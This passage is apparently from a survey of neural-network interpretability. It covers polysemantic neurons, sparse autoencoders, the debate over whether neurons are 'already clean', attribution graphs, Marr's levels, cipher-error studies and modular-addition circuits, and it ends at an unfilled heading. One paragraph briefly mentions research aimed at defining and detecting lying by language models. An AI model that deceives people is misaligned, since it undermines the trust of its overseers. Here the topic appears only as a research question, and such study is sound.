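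A stranger family of neurons in the same network is a more encouraging example. They respond when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other only coarse, gradual changes. *Zoom In* presents them as an unexpected finding and explains why they would be useful. When the background of a photograph is out of focus, the boundary between sharp and blurred regions is often the edge of an object. This is the kind of fact about cameras and scenes that Marr wanted. Examining the network led people to notice its importance, though they still had to supply the fact about blur themselves.

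### Why researchers turned to sparse autoencoders

Most of the programme's early successes involved neurons with one apparent meaning. Polysemantic neurons, which have several, were harder to interpret. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and there is no obvious way to consider them separately.

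*Zoom In* explained such neurons by superposition, citing one circuit as evidence. A neuron in the later part of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network seemed to spread this information over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Because cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers could in principle still distinguish them, and the network would have needed one fewer neuron.

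Language models looked even less promising. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project the same year found that about 1.7% of the neurons it studied were interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two more reasons researchers gave up on neurons. Concepts seemed to take different forms in different layers, and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons.

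Sparse autoencoders offered a way to find the right units if neurons were the wrong ones. They also worked on InceptionV1, the older vision network, whose family of curve detectors has gaps at a few orientations. *Curve Detectors* had explained these gaps partly by other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features that individual neurons had not revealed. The drawback is that researchers study a second network that only approximates the first.

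### "Already clean"

By 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had concluded that the change of direction rested on a mistake. In his October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study neurons directly after all.

Cammarata begins with the circuit that introduced superposition. A network benefits from storing a car feature among dog neurons only if something in a later layer reads it back out. He now says that nothing does, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, denied that it was responding to "some subtle shared feature". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* report, he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have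 in common. He has defended opposite readings of the same neuron, which is a reason to be careful with both. One test would be to check whether the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither a cat nor a car.

Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same but retrained it with later architectural improvements, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easily interpretable. So the original layer was hard to interpret at least partly because of a design fault that engineers had since fixed for other reasons.

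He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks represent unrelated things with the same neuron when they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. He found them readable too, but with coarser categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version has separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against superposition as an explanation of InceptionV1, although a defender could reply that a network with too few neurons may also fail to learn rare features. Whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is also a human judgement, and the person making it could become more generous with experience.

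Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last items have nothing obvious in common, so someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the combination arbitrary.

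For language models he gives estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. The audit puts the poles into three groups:

| Share of neuron poles | Cammarata's description |
|---|---|
| Roughly 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
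| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

Cammarata warns against reading much into the exact figures, which depend on how weak an activation the auditor considers and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some audit mistakes make neurons look more mixed than they are. The *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat", but the audit tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. On small samples of strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. Counting poles separately also raises the headline figure, since a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles.

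### Replies and further tests

Other researchers disputed the essay within days. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

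Goodfire's companion paper answers part of Potts's complaint by testing whether descriptions of neurons yield correct predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents study neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

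These results make it much harder to dismiss the descriptions as after-the-fact stories. The first test was fairly easy, though, because the alternative was random text, and a description as vague as "American places" might separate passages about Colorado from most random ones. The simulations covered only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues think are the ones that matter, since switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

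Shone and Dunlap studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, responds to a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, it makes "John" a more likely answer. The neuron looks polysemantic when described by its inputs, but its output has a single meaning. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of cases.

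The superposition hypothesis may also hold for the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that each transformer layer reads from and adds its results to. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. If that is correct, researchers could read individual neurons even though the information passing between them would still be hard to separate.

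### What a list of jobs leaves unexplained

Even if Cammarata's figures are right and every neuron has a job that a person can describe, those descriptions would not explain how the network answers questions or recognises leopards. That depends on how the jobs of many neurons combine.

A model can need a very large number of neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many are needed if the model's prediction error may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. Across 23 open models, larger ones generally needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The increase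 was much smaller in some other families, and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

These counts are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately, but they show how far that claim is from an explanation. A list of 286,000 accurate descriptions for one token would be too long for anyone to follow and would not show which neurons worked together. It would resemble one of Marr's Type 2 theories. Researchers might do better if the neurons fell into a modest number of groups with clear roles, or if only a few neurons mattered for the question being asked.

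The list would also leave out why the network does well on new cases. A neuron that responds to dog heads may help to recognise dogs, but this doesn't explain how its output leads to the right breed, or what about dogs makes this method reliable. *Zoom In* begins to answer the first question. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later neuron combines them. These connections, which the neurons' labels alone would not reveal, explain how the network can recognise a head facing either way without accepting any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

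### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for finding such combinations in a language model, one prompt at a time, in *Circuit Tracing*. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

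1. **Train a replacement.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons do to their input. Each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. **Fit the replacement to one prompt.** They run the original model on a prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They also add correction terms, called error nodes, for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
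3. **Calculate the influences.** With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes.
4. **Prune and label.** They remove the parts of the graph that have little effect on the answer, group similar features by hand and name the groups.
5. **Intervene.** They suppress or boost the features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

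The calculation in the third step is:

*z*ₜ = Σ *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ + *b*ₜ

Here *z*ₜ is the total input to feature *t*, *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier node *s*, *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection between them, and *b*ₜ is a constant. Each product *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ is the strength of the arrow from *s* to *t* in the graph. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the answer "Austin", the arrow between them has a strength of 2.

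That example comes from one of the clearest graphs. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There was also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use an intermediate step, which its answer alone could not have revealed, since it might simply have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. (The researchers also traced how the model adds numbers.)

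Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers wrote that even in these they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the failures come from the method. Because it copies the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it, which may be the interesting part of answering a multiple-choice question. Error nodes are gaps in the explanation, and they can be large. In an 18-layer test model, the best transcoder without any corrections gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model may give a particular answer because something suppressed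 the alternative. A transcoder could also reproduce a layer's output by a different mechanism from the layer's own, so the interventions on the original model are needed. Each graph covers a single prompt, so the Dallas graph alone does not establish that the model finds other capitals in the same way, although the swap to California is some evidence that it does.

Later projects have tried to fill two of these gaps. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) also trains transcoders for the calculations that produce the attention patterns in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, with about 10 to 20 features active for each token. According to inneratom-ai, the research laboratory Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits made directly from neurons can be both sparse and faithful to the model. Such circuits avoid transcoder errors because they use the neurons themselves, but the attention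 patterns still need a separate explanation.

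## The case for analysing the task before the mechanism

Some researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and psychology argue that people should work out what a network has to compute, and why, before searching it for circuits, because otherwise they won't know what to look for. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) quote the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who remarked in 1961 that a wing would be very puzzling to someone who did not know that birds flew.

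Their main example is deception by language models. They say that before searching for a deception circuit, researchers need a definition of lying that applies to a model and a theory that predicts when a given model will lie. Without these, a search might find parts of the model that respond to any false statement, including honest mistakes.

### Four maps of the same methods

Several papers have sorted interpretability methods by Marr's levels, with different results. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues use four levels, as Marr and Poggio did in 1976, restoring the level of mechanisms that Marr later dropped. They call the contents of this level primitives, meaning the basic operations and representations from which a system builds its algorithms.

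*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) distinguishes research on what a network represents from research on what it does with those representations, and places both at Marr's middle level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying language models with the tools of cognitive science, and uses the middle level mostly for behavioural experiments.

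Induction heads show how much the maps differ. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and an induction head is one that helps continue repeated text. If a passage mentions "Vernon Dursley" and later reaches "Petunia Durs", induction heads help predict "ley" because it followed "Durs" the first time.

| | Induction heads | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
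| He and colleagues | Implementational | Algorithmic |
| Vilas and colleagues | Primitives | Implementational, if they count as feature-finding |
| Davies and Khakzar | Algorithmic | Algorithmic |
| Ku and colleagues | Implementational | Implementational |

The disagreement arises partly because one result can answer two questions. Finding an induction head identifies both a part of the network and a step in a procedure. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is both a direction in a layer's activations and a claim about what the network represents.

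None of the four papers places any of these methods at the top level, the computational one, which He et al. call relatively underexplored. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a later overview, also presents methods for explaining models only at the two lower levels.

The papers disagree about what should fill the gap. Ku et al. start with the training objective, which people choose and therefore understand well. He et al. agree that the objective is known but doubt that it is enough. In evolutionary terms, a brain's only objective is to help produce offspring, yet biologists study its separate abilities. Vilas et al. accordingly analyse one ability at a time.

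Factual recall, such as completing "The capital of France is", illustrates this approach. A fact can be defined as a subject, a relation and an attribute, as in (France, capital, Paris). The computational problem is to supply the attribute, given the subject and relation. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of words associated with the subject, the relation, and the two together, then picks the word with the highest total. If "France" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "euro", and "capital" adds 2 each to "Paris" and "Rome", "Paris" leads with 4 even before the scores for the combination are added. The proposed primitive is a memory made of paired vectors, where one vector detects a pattern such as "France" and the other supplies associated information. Either layers of neurons or attention layers could implement it.

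This definition is precise enough to test. A theorist could also check whether a transformer can solve the problem at all. The explanation of why the model recalls facts is weaker. Vilas and colleagues say that a setting where people expect true answers encourages the ability. Marr's rules about shopping gave a reason to choose addition over other operations, but the demand for true answers gives no comparable reason to store facts in this form.

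Vilas and colleagues also think that incomplete explanations cause practical problems. Researchers had located factual information in the middle layers of a GPT model, but a later study showed that knowing the location did not ensure an effective edit. A step-by-step account of how the model recalls facts might have prevented the mistake. However, such an account would describe an algorithm, so the example supports filling in Marr's middle level more than starting at the top.

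Analysing the task first also has risks. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki argues, according to He et al., that terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology and can mislead people about how a brain is organised. Buzsáki would rather document what neurons do and then ask what functions they could serve. InceptionV1's detectors for the boundary between sharp and blurred regions support this approach, since few people would have thought to look for them.

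Davies and Khakzar wrote in 2024 that, as far as they knew, every circuit found in a full-sized language model had required someone to specify the whole algorithm in advance, so researchers could miss any algorithm they had not imagined. Attribution graphs have since reduced this problem. Vilas and colleagues reply that bottom-up research also rests on assumptions about, for example, whether neurons or directions are the right units, and they recommend working top-down and bottom-up at once.

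### Methods from psychology

Psychologists have long studied minds whose inner workings they could not inspect directly. Ku and colleagues point out that outsiders are in the same position with many leading language models, because the companies that train them do not release the weights.

One example from Ku and colleagues concerns models that accept images. These models easily find an object that differs from the others in a single feature, such as colour. They do worse as the number of other objects grows if only a combination of features marks out the target, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares. People show the same pattern. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that the models process many objects at the same time and that objects with shared features interfere with one another. The evidence about the algorithm is indirect, since another mechanism could produce the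 same errors.

At the computational level, they compare a model's answers with an ideal solution. For any two events *A* and *B*, for example, coherent probabilities satisfy:

*P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A* and *B*) − *P*(*A* or *B*) = 0

Judgments of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7 satisfy this rule. If the last one were 0.8, the total would be −0.1. GPT-4's totals departed from zero systematically, in a pattern similar to people's. Ku and colleagues regard such departures as useful clues to what needs explaining at the lower levels.

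A perfect reasoner would always score zero, but a perfect predictor of human writing would often reproduce human mistakes. GPT-4's answers are errors if its task is to reason, but may be closer to correct if its task is to predict human writing. Anyone who wants to use departures from an ideal as evidence therefore has to decide which problem the network is solving.

### Predicting errors from next-word prediction

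In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors of text. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the ones before it. They predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer was more probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter.

Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Given an input, a predictor looks for the output with the highest *P*(output | input). Because the input is fixed, this is the same as looking for the output with the highest value of:

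*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how probable the output is before anyone considers the input.

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, "bjy" can only mean "owl", so the first factor is zero for "own" and the second makes no difference. For a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly, the first factor may be above zero for similar words. Suppose it is 0.9 for "owl" and 0.03 for "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable in the sentence. The product is then about 33 times as large for "own". GPT-4 made this mistake, writing "own" instead of "owl", when decoding a sentence that should have read "Are they now building a bridge of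 their owl?"

The prediction depends on imperfect learning as well as the training objective, because an ideal predictor that had mastered the cipher would never make the mistake. McCoy and colleagues place their analysis at Marr's computational level and do not suggest that the model actually calculates the two factors.

They tested the prediction with 100 sentences from a news site. They made less probable versions by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and even less probable ones by shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The encoded inputs were about equally improbable in all three groups, so the gap was probably caused by the probability of the output. GPT-4 also restored 97% of ordinary sentences whose words were in reverse order, compared with 53% when the correct answer was a jumble.

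A second prediction was that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of similar difficulty. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | 76% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
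| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse order | 32% |

The common formula in the second row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. As a control for the last row, the researchers had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which web pages mention about equally often. GPT-4 did about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so reversing an order is not hard in itself.

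In one result that did not fit, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have been different.

The second prediction needs little theory, since almost anything that learns does better with practice. The first is more distinctive because it let the researchers anticipate specific wrong answers and write test questions to elicit them, without examining any weights.

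### Ciphers after reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did much better than earlier models but that its performance still depended on probability. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable.

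The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, then came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It joined the first letters of words correctly 100% of the time and the second letters 99.9% of the time, but used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters.

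Other tests found that rarer ciphers were harder. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded every ordinary word with a shift of 3, but only 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o on Atbash, a relatively rare cipher that reverses the alphabet. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate better task instructions, which helped most with uncommon shifts. These may have reminded models to continue from A after reaching Z.

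All these models are now out of date. The theory implied only that some cipher tasks would be harder for language models than others, so better scores do not refute it. But if a model makes no mistakes, its accuracy cannot support the theory. Difficulty could also be measured by how much reasoning a model uses, though this gave mixed results even for o1. In three of the five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both.

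### The shape of an ideal predictor's beliefs

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) used an analysis of next-token prediction to predict a structure inside a network. Their paper, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, concerns text generated by hidden Markov processes, whose symbols depend on a state the observer cannot see.

Suppose a machine has two hidden modes, A and B. In mode A it prints "x" 75% of the time and "y" 25% of the time, and in mode B it does the reverse. After each symbol, it has a 20% chance of switching modes. An ideal predictor begins with a belief of 0.5 that the machine is in mode A. Seeing an "x" raises this to 0.75. The machine may then switch, so the belief about the mode for the next symbol is:

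0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

Repeating the calculation gives a belief for every history.

| Symbols so far | Belief in mode A | Chance that "x" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| x | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| xx | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| xy | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| yx | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future. The last two histories contain the same symbols but lead to different beliefs, because the more recent symbol is better evidence of the current mode.

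With two modes, each belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one mode. Anyone who knows the process can calculate the belief for every possible history and plot the results. For one of the processes Shai and colleagues studied, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in sequences from this process, without giving it any information about the hidden states. They then recorded its activations on many sequences and looked for a linear map from the activations to the calculated beliefs, in which each output coordinate was a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. The plotted outputs formed the fractal.

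Another process showed that the network kept more information than it needed for its next prediction. This process produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to remember it to get the third right. Shai and colleagues recovered beliefs of this kind too, though the information was spread over several layers.

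Few predictions about the inside of a network have been so detailed. But the experiment shows only that the activations contain the beliefs, and showing how the network uses them would require further interventions. The researchers also knew the process that generated the training data because they had chosen it. Nobody has a comparable description of the process that generates English text, so researchers can't calculate in advance what shape to look for in a full-sized language model.

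Even for an artificial process, the hidden Markov description may not be the best one. *Neural Networks Leverage Nominally Quantum and Post-Quantum Representations* (Riechers and colleagues, 2025) considers processes that have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum theory but no finite description in terms of ordinary hidden states. Networks trained on such sequences represented the compact version. (The networks themselves were ordinary ones.)

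### When training does not find the ideal solution

A theory of the task describes a good solution, but training may find a different one. The networks that predicted orbits had the same objective, yet whether they represented ellipses or forces more precisely depended on how many past positions they were given.

Ku and colleagues reply that knowing the ideal is useful even when a system only approximates it, because it shows which departures need explaining. Piotrowski and colleagues provide an example in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, a 2025 follow-up to the belief experiments. An ideal predictor updates its belief one symbol at a time, as in the table above, but a single attention layer has to combine the contributions of all earlier symbols in parallel. The researchers changed the equations for ideal prediction to allow for this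 limit, and the new equations predicted both the arrangement of activations in a one-layer transformer and how strongly it attended to each earlier symbol. In deeper networks, later layers refined the result.

This is a good answer for small networks, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the researchers could make correct predictions about the layer from the task analysis only after they added a fact about the mechanism.

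### When later training changes the goal

Developers now train language models in several stages, starting with next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues left the later stages out of their 2023 analysis, on the grounds that next-word prediction took up much more of the training. After testing o1, they argued that a complete analysis must include every kind of optimisation that shaped a system. On this view, o1 improved because reinforcement learning rewarded good reasoning, and it remained sensitive to probability because it had probably also trained on a great deal of next-word prediction.

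The results are consistent with this account, but many other results would have been too. If every improvement is attributed to the later training and every remaining weakness to the earlier training, no result could count against the theory. To be testable, it would need to predict the size of each effect in advance, which is difficult when companies keep the details of training secret.

Research on reinforcement learning gives some idea of how much the first stage of training still matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved after reinforcement learning but had failed before it when always choosing the most probable next token. After sampling 64 answers to each problem from the original model, the researchers concluded that a short period of this training had mainly made the model more likely to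 produce correct solutions that it could already generate. Longer training modestly improved its reasoning. These findings support starting the analysis with next-word prediction, at least for small models. The balance may differ for leading models, which go through far more reinforcement learning.

### Whether a number read off a model is a theory

A dispute in the psychology of language raises a different objection. The surprisal of a word is a measure of how unexpected it is in its context:

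surprisal = −log₂ *P*(word | context)

According to Surprisal Theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001, people find words harder to process when their surprisal is higher. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers often place the theory at Marr's computational level, and many now take the probabilities from whichever language model best fits their reading-time data.

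Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) argue in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that surprisal does not amount to a computational theory. They compared three older models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia correlated strongly (0.92) on a large set of sentence endings.

The researchers then treated each earlier layer as if it were the last and read off its ten most probable next tokens. In Pythia's first layers, few of these were real words, but the share rose steeply and levelled off around the tenth of 13 layers. RoBERTa began with many real words, lost most of them in the middle layers and then recovered them. GPT-2 kept a fairly high share throughout, apart from a drop just before the end. The researchers concluded that the models calculate surprisal in different ways and are not interchangeable.

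These experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem. In Marr's scheme, devices with different algorithms can share a computational theory, just as a decimal register and a binary one both add. Some of the differences may also come from the method. Pythia uses one table to turn tokens into activations and another to turn activations back into tokens. The researchers think this explains the lack of real words in its early layers.

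Their better argument is that a probability doesn't explain what readers are computing or why. Hale's original version tied surprisal to the possible grammatical structures of a sentence, but such claims tend to disappear when researchers simply choose the model that fits best. A good fit can mean little, as the Natural Stories Corpus shows. More than 120 papers have cited this collection of reading times, but in 2025 its maintainers disclosed that the times in the original release were misaligned by one word. Studies that relied on that release had matched each word's surprisal with the reading time for a neighbouring word, and surprisal had still seemed to predict the effort of reading each word.

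McCoy and colleagues also took probabilities from GPT-2, but they used them to check that their groups of test sentences differed in probability. They expected GPT-4 to do worse on the improbable sentences because of an argument about next-word prediction. If they had only found that GPT-4's accuracy rose and fell with GPT-2's probabilities, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues could fairly have made the same complaint about them.

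## Which level an explanation of a circuit reaches

Ku and colleagues place both induction heads and sparse autoencoders at Marr's implementational level. If this were right for circuit research in general, the research could show where in a network a computation happens but not how it works. Addition, the task in Marr's cash register example, is a good test of this claim. People already know what addition is and why it is useful, so it is fairly easy to tell what they learn from examining a network.

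### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right, but needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer the rest.

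The researchers concluded that the trained network adds by rotation. It treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds the angles. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Turn each input into a sine and a cosine.** The input *a* becomes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and *b* becomes cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
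2. **Combine them with trigonometric identities.** These give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. **Score every possible answer *c*.** Another identity gives the score:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

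The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* and *c* differ by a multiple of 113, that is, when *c* is the right answer.

A smaller case is easy to work out by hand. With a modulus of 7 and a frequency of 1, *w* is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the first step gives cosines of −0.901 and −0.223 and sines of 0.434 and −0.975. The second step gives:

cos(8*w*) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62

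sin(8*w*) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78

The third step gives these scores:

| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The highest score belongs to 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7.

With a modulus of 113, one frequency is enough in principle but leaves little room for error, because the right answer scores 1 and two wrong answers always score about 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and no other answer would score more than about 2.6.

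### Tests and corrections

Tom Lieberum, one of the researchers, found the first clue when he noticed that activity inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all input pairs and answers.

Ablations, in which researchers remove part of a network's activity and measure the effect, supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the prediction error by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Simple formulas, each using a single frequency, closely matched the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those activations with the formulas' values raised the error by only 3% and did not affect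 accuracy.

Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to study training. They measured how well the network would have done at each stage using only its five final frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, long before the network improved at all on new pairs. The sudden success was therefore the end of a gradual process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this kind of delayed learning as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

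The account's second step had a gap. The trigonometric identities multiply sines and cosines together, but each neuron only adds up weighted inputs and turns negative totals into zero. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

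Yip and colleagues filled this gap for a variant of the network that first averages the two inputs. They showed that each neuron in effect calculates the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. Adding up the neurons approximates the whole area, which a standard integral gives exactly:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

ReLU turns negative values into zero. The phase *φ* says where a neuron's wave starts, and the integral runs over a full circle of phases. The right-hand side is the score from the third step, multiplied by a constant. This explains why the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, and why each neuron's output wave has twice the phase of its input wave. The researchers found that the account also held for another 150 networks.

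Two papers from 2026 took this further for simpler networks without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that the scores from any single neuron are noisy, but that the noise cancels when the phases are balanced. They also explained how each neuron ends up with one frequency. Several frequencies compete during training, and the one that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows how to set the weights directly, using cosines with random phases, and proves that the resulting network almost certainly gives the right answer if it has enough neurons. For this task, people can now meet Lillicrap and Kording's standard of writing an equally good network without training it.

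The number of frequencies need not be five. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks that learned addition modulo 31 relied on an average of 6.7 frequencies with the usual training method and 9.3 with an alternative learning rule.

### Addition in language models

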